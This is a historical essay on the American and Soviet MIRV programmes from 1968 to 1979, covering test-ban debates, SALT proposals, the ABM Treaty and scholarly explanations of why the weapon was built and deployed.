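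Two-thirds might be good enough for retaliating against cities, but it would be poor for destroying nearly all of an enemy's silos before he could fire. Perez similarly thought the United States would probably not be confident enough in its MIRV, as it stood in July 1969, to deploy it for anything except "assured destruction", the Pentagon's term for destroying the Soviet Union as a functioning society in retaliation. The point of no return therefore came earlier for a MIRV aimed at cities than for one aimed at silos. Soviet planners would have had trouble telling which point the Americans had reached, and Perez doubted that anyone could persuade the Soviets that it was only the earlier one.

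### Whether to test on the eve of talks

The idea of banning the tests was older than the tests themselves. In January 1967 State Department officials proposed a general ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs answered that nobody could verify it without inspections. (Kieninger counts McNamara among MIRV's opponents at this point, which is hard to reconcile with his decisions of 1964 and 1965 or with his praise for the weapon in *Life* later in 1967.)

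The question became urgent in June 1968, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson that he was ready to discuss strategic arms more concretely. The Air Force and the Navy planned to begin full MIRV flight tests in August. The assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs sent McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, a memorandum titled *MIRV Testing*, which proposed delaying the tests until the end of the year.

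The proposal covered only flights in which the bus left the plane of its trajectory once and released more than one re-entry vehicle, or left its trajectory more than once. Engineers could continue simpler flights, and the Air Force and the Navy both said that this would still let them deploy on time. The delay would cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million and the Navy nothing.

In return, the United States would keep the option of a test ban. The assistant secretary also feared that testing a major new weapon just before talks on halting the arms race would look bad abroad, and might lead the Soviets, who seemed to be taking the talks seriously, to use them for propaganda instead. Although he wanted to delay MIRV, he too planned to explain it publicly by pointing to Soviet missile defences. Whenever the tests took place, he wanted the Pentagon to avoid publicity about a new system and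 describe them as part of its continuing effort to get through those defences.

The Pentagon's systems analysts agreed with him. Foster's research office accepted that the deployment date would hold but still objected. Its representative, a Dr Wilson, thought that the United States would negotiate from a stronger position after the tests, and that the Pentagon should minimize delays and the costs they added.

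The first test took place on 16 August. Kieninger writes that the Joint Chiefs approved the American negotiating position after the test, but the document he cites is dated 14 August. A few days after the test, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks planned for that autumn did not begin.

Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the talks, later argued that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRV and ABM. The delegation's instructions left room for a ban, since they required the delegates to refer any Soviet proposal on MIRV to Washington. But Clifford opposed a ban, and Johnson and Rusk had avoided raising the subject with the Joint Chiefs for fear of a fight. It is far from certain that they would have had that fight in Johnson's last months in office. In November 1968, after Nixon's election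 victory, Clifford predicted that the new administration might need a year to get back to the same point. The talks opened in November 1969, and the tests continued throughout that year.

### The House inquiry

Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Nixon in April 1969 to urge an immediate joint moratorium on MIRV tests. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a moratorium "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions". By early summer more than forty senators supported Brooke's proposal to negotiate a moratorium. Similar resolutions in the House had 113 sponsors and went to the subcommittee on national security policy, which heard 15 witnesses over eight days of hearings in July and August.

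MIRV's critics were worried because they expected it to work very well, whereas opponents of the Safeguard missile defence doubted that Safeguard would work. MIRV's critics told the subcommittee that existing American missiles could overwhelm Soviet defences. They also said that if those defences grew unexpectedly, the United States would have time to respond less provocatively, for example by building more submarines or strengthening its silos. The subcommittee reported estimates that putting MIRVs on American missiles would cost $10 billion to $20 billion.

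Newspapers were already suggesting it was too late for a moratorium, but the subcommittee found "no firm evidence" that either side had reached the point of no return. Foster had testified that he knew nobody in the intelligence agencies who thought the Soviet Union had finished testing its multiple warheads. American tests were due to end in June 1970, but the subcommittee thought the Soviets could be confident that the United States, as an open society, was not secretly deploying the weapon, particularly if they saw none of the further test flights that normally follow deployment.

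The American half of this finding is weaker than the Soviet half. Perez agreed that the United States could hardly have deployed MIRVs in secret, but three months earlier he had concluded that the weapon was probably close to usable for retaliation. In effect, the subcommittee was saying that the Soviets might trust the Americans not to use what they had learned.

Its recommendations, published on 9 October 1969, were also more cautious than its findings. It agreed with the sponsors that MIRV threatened the nuclear balance and that the chance to halt it was "fast slipping away", but it advised the House against passing their resolutions, saying this "would not greatly enhance, and might impair" the chances of a solution. It wanted the executive branch to give high priority to a freeze within the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), together with side agreements on how each country would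 conduct its missile launches. It also rejected the idea that the United States should give up MIRV regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

There was a good case for this, since a one-sided ban would have been hard to defend and a vague one easy to evade. But the United States was eight months from the end of its tests, and SALT had no starting date. Later in October, Senator Edmund Muskie (1969), in *Importance of Arms Limitation Negotiations*, proposed that the United States avoid the delay by halting its own multiple-warhead tests for six months and resuming them after that only if the Soviet Union tested. Muskie thought the risk was small because the United States could finish developing MIRV much faster than the Soviet Union could build a large missile defence.

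In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke that called for an immediate suspension of the deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. It was broader than his original proposal, but it did not bind the president. An amendment that would have prohibited Safeguard had failed by a single vote in August 1969, with the vice president breaking the tie. Senators probably found Brooke's resolution easier to support because it committed them to so little. The resolution also came very late, since Ruchonnet dates the first production unit of the new Minuteman re-entry system to April 1970.

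### "Stop Where We Are"

The most ambitious proposal came from inside the administration. In May 1969 Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of land-based and submarine missiles, bombers and defences, and not test MIRVs or other new re-entry vehicles. Both could continue research and fire their existing missiles to check that they worked.

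According to the National Security Council's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* of 19 June, Gerard Smith's agency calculated that 79% of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under this proposal. Smith thought that 44% would survive without any agreement, a difference of about 370 missiles in a force of 1,054. The difference was due to MIRVs. The agency expected that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9, so 400 of these missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every Minuteman silo. If both sides had MIRVs, the Soviet Union would eventually gain more from them because its missiles were larger.

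The breadth of the freeze also made it easier to check. A CIA representative explained that if an agreement prohibits nearly everything, almost any new activity is grounds for suspicion. If it allows some new missiles and forbids others, analysts have to work out which kind they are looking at. Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff saw a drawback. Because the United States would be holding back its own programmes, it would find every ambiguous Soviet activity alarming, and it could not respond without breaking the agreement.

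Major General Royal Allison, representing the Joint Chiefs, objected that a ban on MIRVs or on testing them would mean controlling technology, which was "neither feasible nor desirable". Gerard Smith answered that this would make arms control senseless, since arms control consists of controlling technology. He gave the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests as an example. He added that an arms race that continued in whatever areas an agreement left open might even cost more. He also pointed out that the people who would monitor the agreement were confident they could do it, and that the doubts came from people who would not have that job.

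Smith had the stronger argument about whether a freeze was feasible, at least in principle. Whether it was desirable depended on whether the United States wanted MIRVs for some purpose that a freeze could not serve.

### Nixon's questions and Wheeler's answers

According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting that June, Nixon dismissed "Stop Where We Are" as "a gimmick" and compared it to a ceasefire in Vietnam. But he asked Wheeler why they should not stop testing for a year, and whether it would bother him. Wheeler said it would, because the Americans could not yet be satisfied with their system, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs.

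Nixon asked why MIRV mattered, and whether the reason was that it could hit additional targets. "Targets," Wheeler replied, adding that Minuteman III could achieve good accuracy. He also had missile defence in mind, since he mentioned the danger that a single interceptor posed to a cluster. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, also opposed a ban because it would limit targeting. These private answers are closer to what Foster had told the Senate in 1968 than to the Pentagon's public case in 1969. Later in the meeting Nixon said that the ability to attack Soviet forces "can be an asset".

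Not everyone in the Pentagon opposed a pause. In *The SWWA Proposal*, later that month, Melvin Laird rejected the full freeze but told Kissinger that a joint moratorium on multiple-warhead tests and new deployments during the negotiations could be useful, because it would restrain the Soviet Union and keep a wider agreement possible. Laird said only that the government should not yet rule out a MIRV ban, though Kieninger reads his position as an admission that a ban was in the American interest. By September, Laird opposed a ban.

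On 1 August, Wheeler presented the Joint Chiefs' 15 objections to a moratorium. Several concerned cheating. Others concerned the terms of the exchange, because the Soviet Union could finish about 300 more ICBM launchers already under construction while the United States stopped testing. Wheeler thought that if the Soviets agreed to start no new launchers, the fair American concession was to start none either. Another objection was that the Soviets would have less reason to conclude the talks if a moratorium had already given them what they wanted.

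Wheeler also recalled that the Soviet Union had ended a moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961 and then conducted 113 tests within a year. Gerard Smith had already disputed this precedent in June, saying that the United States had been the first to announce that it felt free to resume testing. Kissinger replied that the United States had not actually resumed, and that he did not see how Smith's point helped the case for a new moratorium.

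At the meeting of senior officials on 29 September, Kissinger asked why the United States did not want a test ban. Packard answered that a ban would stop the Americans but not the Soviets, because Congress would never pay for secret tests. This account comes from a member of the National Reconnaissance Office staff, who heard about the meeting the next day from an officer on the Joint Staff. If it is accurate, Packard assumed that the Soviet Union could get useful results from tests the United States would fail to detect. The intelligence agencies disagreed with him on this point.

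### Continuing without a decision to continue

The tests were already scheduled, so Nixon only had to decline each proposal to stop them. He did not allow Gerard Smith, who also led the American delegation to SALT, to present "Stop Where We Are". In July Nixon instructed him to explore Soviet intentions without revealing the full range of arrangements the United States might consider. In October Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

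Kieninger attributes this mostly to a wish to regain nuclear superiority through technology, since the United States had stopped adding missiles and the Soviet Union had not. Nixon and Kissinger also wanted to use the arms talks to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and did not want to give the Soviets an early agreement without getting something in return. Members of Kissinger's staff were more sympathetic to a ban, and one of them, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, called Gerard Smith's proposal "intriguing".

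When the delegations met in Helsinki in November and December 1969, neither side raised MIRVs. Nixon had expected the Soviets to ask for limits on flight tests, and Gerard Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise the issue. The Soviets may also have had little interest in a ban by then. In March 1970 the State Department official Ronald Spiers argued for banning MIRVs in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), but acknowledged that the United States could now stop testing and still confidently deploy a MIRV to get through Soviet defences. The Soviet Union was not that far along, so a ban would have prevented it from catching up.

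Each successful American test made a ban safer for the United States and less attractive to the Soviet Union, which made the whole campaign for a ban more difficult. By the time the administration formally proposed one, in April 1970, the tests had achieved most of their purpose. Kieninger calls the first months of Nixon's presidency a unique opportunity to stop the race, but concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted a freeze. An American offer in early 1969 would still have had a better chance than one made a year later.

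### Did sunk cost keep the programme going?

The claim that the government continued with MIRV because it had already spent so much on it could mean several things, only one of which describes a mistake in reasoning.

Suppose a government has spent $7 billion on a programme that will cost another $3 billion to finish and will then be worth $5 billion. The government should never have started it, because the total cost is $10 billion. But finishing it now makes sense, since $3 billion buys something worth $5 billion. If circumstances change and the finished programme would be worth only $2 billion, the government should stop. The $7 billion is already gone and should not affect either decision. Someone who insists on finishing in the second case, so that the $7 billion will not have been wasted, commits the sunk cost fallacy.

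Contracts, jobs and schedules involve future costs, since cancelling a programme can lead to termination fees and layoffs. A company or member of Congress who wants to avoid these costs may be putting a private or local interest ahead of the national one, but is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

None of Wheeler's 15 objections rests on money already spent, and neither do the arguments of Allison, Packard and Laird or the research office's 1968 objection. None of them includes a figure for past spending, which anyone arguing from it would presumably have given. The House subcommittee's estimate of $10 billion to $20 billion covers the whole programme, not just the amount spent by 1969. Much of that money must still have been unspent in October, since no MIRVed missile was in service and the Navy had yet to complete most of its 31 submarine conversions.

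The research office's complaint about the expense of delay comes closest to a cost argument. It was legitimate to raise because this was a future cost, but the extra $5 million to $10 million was at most a tenth of one percent of the lowest estimate for the programme.

Some people argued from the fact that MIRV was nearly finished. The clearest example is Muskie, who used it to support a pause. If little work remained, the United States could stop for six months and still finish in time. Perez noted that the Navy could keep converting submarines for Poseidon under a ban, which would shorten the delay if the agreement collapsed. A programme that needs little work to finish can often be interrupted without much harm. Completing MIRV also meant facing whatever the Soviet Union did in response. Spiers warned that without limits the Soviets could have up to 3,300 warheads capable of destroying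 silos by the end of the decade.

The deployment schedule had more influence. Even the official who wanted to postpone the 1968 tests accepted the deployment date as fixed, and argued that postponing them would not delay it. But the Pentagon could move that date for its own reasons. According to the *FY1969 McNamara Budget Document*, the secretary of defense recommended delaying Minuteman III by another six months and, at the same time, cancelling the Mark 17 warhead, even though money had already been spent on it.

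Jobs and contracts do not appear in these officials' arguments either. Their absence is weaker evidence, because an official would be unlikely to defend a contractor's payroll in a top secret memorandum about Soviet missiles. The companies also had other ways of reaching Congress, where jobs and contracts may well have mattered more than in the White House. Still, sunk cost has much less weight in the surviving arguments than people often assume.

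They give more support to Hughes's idea that a programme gains momentum as other plans come to depend on it. Wheeler wrote that the adequacy of American forces depended on the "timely deployment of MIRV". MIRV had also been McNamara's answer to generals who wanted more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so giving it up in 1969 would have reopened the question of how many to build.

Wheeler and Packard nevertheless acted as though the programme could still be stopped despite this momentum. Wheeler warned that moratoriums tend to become treaties in practice, and Packard expected Congress to withhold money for tests once a ban was in place. Both men evidently believed that a pause might become permanent, so they fought hard against even a short one.

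## 1970 to 1979: the ABM Treaty, continued deployment and the Soviet MIRV

In April 1970, two months before the first Minuteman III missiles entered service, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs on terms the other was almost certain to refuse. In 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty, which kept missile defences too small to justify MIRVs, but the United States continued to deploy MIRVs anyway. The Soviet Union began deploying its own, on larger missiles, in the mid-1970s.

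### The two proposals of April 1970

The first full round of SALT was due to open in Vienna that month, and at the end of March the Nixon administration still had no position. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, which is in the State Department's published records, Kissinger told officials to prepare four options. Three permitted MIRVs. The other banned them and either prohibited missile defences or limited them to Washington and Moscow. Raymond Garthoff, who ran the delegation's staff, turned these into an 82-page paper in three days.

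Kissinger later compared the National Security Council's meeting on 8 April to Kabuki, the stylised Japanese theatre, because every department used the same facts to reach a different conclusion. According to Kieninger, Nixon favoured the Pentagon's option, which reduced the number of missiles and left MIRVs alone, but he became bored and let Kissinger choose. (Kieninger identifies Kissinger's choice as an option that, by his own description, permitted MIRVs. The offer in Vienna included a ban, so he has probably mixed up two of the options.)

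The two governments proposed different bans:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The test ban the United States proposed would have done little to limit its own program, because it was about to finish its tests. It could have kept making MIRVs and stored them in case the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union had not started testing, so the ban would have stopped it from catching up. Inspectors would also have seen the upper stages and warheads of Soviet missiles, whose designs were top secret. In a chapter of the book by Krepon and colleagues, the Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin note that the two countries did not agree to inspections this intrusive until 1991.

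The Soviet proposal had the opposite problem. It would have let Soviet engineers keep testing until they had a working MIRV, while the United States had to shut down production lines that were already running. Without inspectors, the Americans would have had little chance of finding out what Soviet factories were making.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger proposed a ban because Congress wanted one, and added the inspection demand to make sure that the Soviets would turn it down. According to Arbatov and Dvorkin, Soviet leaders also thought the offer was meant to fail. But Kieninger infers the motive from the terms of the offer and quotes no document in which Nixon or Kissinger states it. Nixon may have meant to trade away the inspection demand. In June 1969, according to the minutes of the National Security Council, he told officials to raise on-site inspection and, if they gave it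 away, to "get something for it".

But his negotiators never traded it. John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon in May 1970 that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed. A month later McCloy wrote that the demand for inspectors exposed the government to the charge that its proposal "has not been a reasonable one".

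In November the Soviets renewed their offer in Helsinki, and McCloy's committee suggested adding a ban on flight tests to it. The committee noted, in records held by the National Security Archive, that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection. Adding one would have produced a combined ban on testing, production and deployment. Kieninger thinks this was the only kind of ban the Soviets could still accept once the American tests were over. If Nixon had wanted a ban, he could easily have tried this. Whatever he and Kissinger intended in April, by the end of the year they were evidently content with the refusal.

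Accounts differ on whether the Soviets would have accepted a better offer. An American interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, recalled senior Soviet officials saying that their government would have agreed to a ban on MIRV tests, even one that left the United States as the only country to have tested them. Kissinger believed the opposite, and wrote in 1983 that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009) contrasts this with the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who thought that the Americans had not tried hard to get a ban because their MIRVs were ready.

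In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Michael Krepon concludes that hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary and that both governments designed their offers to avoid a ban. His conclusion fits the proposals better than the view that only the Americans were insincere, because the Soviet offer left the Soviet Union free to do what it most needed to do.

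### What the ABM Treaty changed

The two sides agreed more easily about defences. The Soviets quickly accepted the American suggestion of limiting them to the capitals, which would let them keep the Moscow system. Kissinger's scientific advisers preferred a complete ban on ABMs because it would be the cheapest and most stable choice, and probably the quickest to negotiate. The White House and the Pentagon opposed a ban, partly because Soviet defences were the Pentagon's justification for MIRV. In July 1970, in a memorandum that Kieninger quotes, David Packard, one of the Pentagon's most senior officials, told Kissinger that a Soviet defence around Moscow would make it "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress".

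In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked about a complete ban on ABMs, but Nixon stopped Gerard Smith from proposing one. According to the Atomic Archive, the two countries signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

The United States had 1,710 long-range missiles. If each had carried only one warhead, and each of the 200 permitted Soviet interceptors had destroyed a warhead, more than 1,500 would still have remained. A Soviet first strike would have reduced that number, but the interceptors could protect only two places. If American officials had wanted MIRVs mainly to get past Soviet defences, they should at least have considered stopping deployment.

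"We did not really consider giving [MIRVs] up," the physicist Richard Garwin recalled in 1983, in a passage that *The Origin of MIRV* reproduces. Officials argued that the Soviets would never accept a ban because only the Americans had tested MIRVs. *The Origin of MIRV* adds that the Nixon administration may even have sped up deployment. The Air Force finished deploying its 550 Minuteman IIIs in June 1975, and the last of the 31 converted Poseidon submarines left dry dock in the spring of 1978. Together the missiles and submarines added about 5,000 warheads, bringing the American strategic total to almost 10,000.

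Around May 1973, a year after the ABM Treaty, the United States still planned to add 200 Minuteman IIIs and 80 Poseidons, which would carry about 1,400 warheads. It is hard to see these as insurance against a defence that the Soviet Union had just agreed not to build and would have needed years to complete. Either country could have abandoned the treaty, and Arbatov and Dvorkin think MIRVs helped to bring it about, since thousands of extra warheads made a national defence look hopeless. These are reasonable arguments for having some MIRVs, or for being able to produce them quickly, but they don't easily explain adding so many.

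### Why deployment continued

Inertia probably does not fully explain why deployment continued, though it is the easiest explanation to believe, because the factories were running, the Navy had a schedule for its submarines, and deployment would continue unless somebody stopped it. The government shut down Safeguard, its own missile defence, almost as soon as it became operational, after about twenty years of work on ABMs. Nixon was also willing to change the plans for Minuteman III. In May 1973 he approved an offer to stop at 350 missiles if the Soviet Union put no MIRVs on its land-based missiles. He had reason to expect a refusal, so this may have been a gesture with little risk, but he evidently did not think the programme was beyond his control.

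Some officials defended MIRV as a bargaining chip. In testimony that Krepon quotes, John Foster told Congress in 1970 that it would help the American position in SALT. A bargaining chip is useful only if its owner is prepared to give it up, and the Interim Agreement did not limit MIRVs. By March 1974 Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, were discussing by telephone how the administration had "nothing left to offer the Soviets". Kissinger privately considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine instead, in return for limits on Soviet MIRVs.

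Counterforce is a better explanation, but the timing doesn't fit it well, because planners chose targets partly to suit the warheads they expected to have. The list of targets in the American war plan grew from 10,000 sites in 1967 to about 16,000 in 1971 and 25,000 in the mid-1970s. Arbatov and Dvorkin quote the American scholar Ronald Tammen, who found that planners expecting MIRVs added quite unimportant targets and assigned several warheads to the important ones.

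Silos were a more demanding target. In early 1974 Schlesinger announced better guidance for Minuteman III, which would double its accuracy, and recommended a new warhead with about twice the yield for the same weight. By the lethality rule, the two changes together would make each warhead

$$2^2 \times 2^{2/3} \approx 6.3$$

times as lethal against a silo. (The Soviets were strengthening their silos in the same years, which cancelled some of the gain.) By then the United States had already deployed, or was about to deploy, well over half of its MIRVed missiles. The wish to destroy silos therefore explains why it improved its MIRVs better than why it kept deploying them in 1972.

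The wish for a lead over the Soviet Union fits 1972 best. Nixon remembered the Cuban missile crisis as a time of ten-to-one American superiority, and regretted losing it. Early in his presidency, according to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*, his advisers discussed "dominance" as one of five strategic options, partly for its political and psychological value. In August 1971 he told the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". A few weeks after the signing, Kissinger assured senators that the agreements had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had an advantage, and that the American lead in warheads would last even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

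The administration also needed that lead to defend the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs to America's 1,054 and 740 submarine missiles to its 656. An official who handled relations with Congress warned that most Americans would want to know why their country had settled for fewer. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones to about 3,700. (Neither figure is a simple count of missiles. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs yet, so its 3,700 presumably includes clusters or expected deployments.)

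Melvin Laird later described MIRV as a cheap way to modernise when Congress was hostile to defence spending, and Kissinger called it a counterweight to the growing number of Soviet missiles. During the SALT I negotiations, the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. Nixon and Kissinger thus had a reason for MIRV that the ABM Treaty did not affect. Inertia also favoured MIRV, because a programme already in production was the cheapest way to get what they wanted.

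In the summer of 1969 Gerard Smith had warned the National Security Council about agreements that left some weapons out. "You divert the arms race into the permitted channels," he said, and "might fool yourself that you have accomplished something". The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so a country that wanted more warheads had to put more of them on each missile. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, both understood this. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev reminds Nixon that they had agreed to allow certain improvements, and says that the Soviet Union has "developed a MIRV but that is all".

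### The Soviet MIRV

The Soviet Union deployed three types of MIRVed ICBM, here under their American names:

| Missile | Design bureau | Launch weight | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | Yuzhnoye, in Dnepropetrovsk | 71 tons | 4 |
| SS-18 | Yuzhnoye | 211 tons | 8, later 10 |
| SS-19 | Vladimir Chelomei's bureau, in Moscow | 105 tons | 6 |

Kieninger dates the first Soviet MIRV deployment to 1974, and Arbatov and Dvorkin date it to 1975. The difference may be due to the SS-18, which a table in *The Origin of MIRV* lists as first entering service in 1974 with a single very large warhead. The first Soviet MIRVed submarine missile followed in 1977 or 1978 and carried three warheads, compared with ten on the American Poseidon.

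The Soviet government had meant to choose between the SS-17 and the SS-19, but each missile's design bureau had powerful patrons, who prevented a choice both at the design stage and after flight tests ended in October 1975. The Strategic Rocket Forces received both missiles. The leadership ignored a suggestion from military experts to save money by modernising only one. Some of the experts preferred the SS-17 because a missile with four warheads is a less tempting target than one with six. But the leaders wanted as many warheads as possible, and eventually deployed 150 SS-17s and 300 SS-19s.

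Arbatov and Dvorkin describe Soviet planners who calculated the results of nuclear exchanges without asking whether their weapons made war more likely. Nobody had to justify a missile to a legislature or independent analysts. They write that in senior government circles it "would have been heretical" to suggest that a better ability to destroy American missiles might provoke an American attack.

They nevertheless present the Soviet MIRV largely as a response to the American one. The Soviet Union wanted to match the growing number of American warheads and to get past the missile defence it expected the United States to build. The dates are consistent with this. The Soviet government approved the MIRVed heavy missile in 1969, after McNamara had described the American MIRV in *Life* and the Air Force had begun to test it, but before the United States had deployed any. If they are right, the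 Soviets reacted to the tests and announcements, and a ban in 1970 would have had to stop a Soviet programme already in progress.

The American example explains less about the scale of the Soviet programme. It does not explain why the Soviet Union built two light missiles when one would have been enough. The ABM Treaty removed each country's need to get past the other's defences, but neither stopped its MIRV programme. The large Soviet payloads came from earlier engineering choices. Soviet warheads had been heavy and Soviet solid-fuel rockets were poor, so designers had built big liquid-fuel missiles. Once they had smaller warheads, they could fit many on each missile. The Soviet heavy missile could eventually lift 8.8 tons, while a Minuteman could lift about one.

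For American silos, the difference from the older Soviet missiles was enormous. *The Origin of MIRV* gives American estimates of Soviet yields and accuracy, which can be put into the formula for kill chances from the start of this history, with the 300-pound silo that York used:

- **SS-9 with a cluster of three warheads, 1971.** Each has 3.5 megatons and a CEP of one nautical mile, which gives about a 27% chance of destroying the silo.
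- **SS-19, 1975.** Each of six warheads has 0.55 megatons and a CEP of 0.19 miles, which gives about 92%.
- **Improved SS-19, 1979.** The CEP falls to 0.14 miles, which gives about 99%.

On these figures, the weapon that supporters of Safeguard had feared in 1969 was poorly suited to destroying silos, while its MIRVed successors were very effective. The SS-17s and SS-19s alone could carry about 2,400 warheads, more than two for every American ICBM silo. The real chances of destroying a silo were lower, because the United States was strengthening its silos, and the estimates may have overstated the accuracy of Soviet guidance. Kieninger reports that the Soviet Union added about 500 ICBM warheads a year and that some analysts expected 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but his source for this, a research note by Pavel Podvig, is titled "The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't". Even if an attack had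 destroyed every silo, the American submarines at sea would have survived.

The Soviet Union was also more vulnerable to accurate American MIRVs, because it kept most of its warheads in silos. From the mid-1970s, it began preparing to launch its missiles on warning, using new radars and satellites to detect an attack. York had warned the Senate about this response.

### The "MIRV mistake" and Kissinger's regret

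By the spring of 1973 the White House wanted to limit MIRVs, which it had declined to ban three years earlier. Kissinger warned Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that unlimited Soviet MIRVs "eventually could place us in a disadvantageous position". Every agency now agreed that the United States should accept some restrictions of its own in order to limit them. The State Department wanted to freeze all MIRVs, which would have left the Soviets with none but would probably have ended Trident. The Defense Department refused to endanger Trident and wanted to ban MIRVs only on heavy missiles. Nixon approved a compromise, a freeze on land-based MIRVs that would have stopped Minuteman III at 350 missiles.

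That May Brezhnev flatly rejected the proposal, which would have let the United States keep its land-based MIRVs while the Soviet Union could have had none. In August Kissinger admitted to Schlesinger that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered to let the Soviets keep more missiles in return for fewer MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers. In November, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed that each country could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The United States planned to deploy only 1,046 (550 Minutemen and 496 Poseidons), so the limit did not require it to give up any.

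Soon after that meeting Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970, when he still had the choice. Krepon, who quotes the briefing in Arms Control Wonk, thinks this lacked candour, because everyone involved had known what would follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* similarly complains that Kissinger had suggested nobody told him what MIRVs would lead to, although the Senate had expressed overwhelming concern about them. In 1983 Kissinger went further and wrote that there was no adequate solution "except to seek to eliminate multiple warheads", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

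Kieninger calls the decision the "MIRV mistake". In his account, Nixon and Kissinger gambled that technology would restore American superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviets would follow, and so gave the Soviet Union the chance to overtake the United States. He is probably right that the gamble failed to achieve its aim, since Kissinger was soon trying to undo it.

The claim about speed is weaker. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, American analysts had once expected Soviet MIRVed ICBMs in 1971, but they arrived three or four years later than that. In 1969 the arms control agency forecast that heavy Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978, which was close to the truth. However, Schlesinger said in 1974 that Soviet tests had begun sooner than expected, so the forecasts had presumably changed. The Americans clearly underestimated how quickly the Soviets would improve their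 guidance in the late 1970s.

Kissinger's staff also saw the danger. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a guide to defending the agreements, lists the objection that the Soviets "can catch up to us in MIRV" while the United States could not catch up in numbers of missiles. So Nixon and Kissinger seem to have known that the lead in MIRVs would be temporary and taken it anyway. They mainly misjudged how much they would mind losing it.

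Nixon and Kissinger might not have been able to get a MIRV ban even if they had wanted one. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's closest aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a MIRV ban and strict ABM limits on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept them. According to the Defense Department's official history, the department insisted throughout the talks that SALT must not make American inferiority permanent. Nixon did overrule conservatives on other subjects, such as relations with China, so Krepon thinks that domestic politics mattered without being decisive.

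SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, finally limited the number of warheads on each existing type of missile. It still allowed each country 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, up to 820 of them on land. That month the Pentagon chose the largest version of the MX, a new ten-warhead ICBM, citing the improved accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 as justification for the missile. In May 1978 the negotiators had discussed banning all new ICBMs, but this would have stopped the MX, so they allowed each country one new type.

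## 1973 to 2016: scholars on why MIRV was built

In August 1973, three years after the first Minuteman III missiles entered service, Herbert York published a 24-page report on the origins of MIRV. He concluded that the United States would have had the weapon by the early 1970s whatever officials had decided. Scholars have disagreed about this ever since, partly because they have not all tried to explain the same decision and partly because York made two claims at once.

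### York's two claims

York's first claim, about development, was that several largely unrelated military needs had each started a line of engineering, and that people and ideas then moved between the lines. Closing one line would have achieved little, York wrote in a passage that *The Origin of MIRV* reproduces, because development "would simply have bypassed any barrier". The second claim was about deployment. Once engineers had a working MIRV, there were several arguments for deploying it, and York thought that more than one of them would have been enough on its own.

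Both claims depend on there being spare routes to the same result. Suppose four programmes could each have led to a MIRV, and an official who tries to stop any one of them has a 70% chance of success. If the four attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

so the weapon gets through about three times in four. But the attempts would not have been independent, because every route to a MIRV on an American missile went through the office of the Secretary of Defense. McNamara could have left the satellite stages and the Polaris A-3 alone and simply refused to pay for a bus. He would then have had to win one argument instead of four. York's reasoning works against an opponent who attacks the technology piece by piece, but much less well against one who controls the money for putting the pieces together.

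York could reply that if McNamara had refused to approve the bus, the next secretary, Clark Clifford, would have approved it. That is plausible, but the Air Force took about five years to get from the contract for full development of the bus to the first missiles in service, so approval in 1968 would have delayed MIRVs until about 1973. The claim that they would have come eventually is easier to defend than York's claim that the result at the beginning of the 1970s would have been "about the same".

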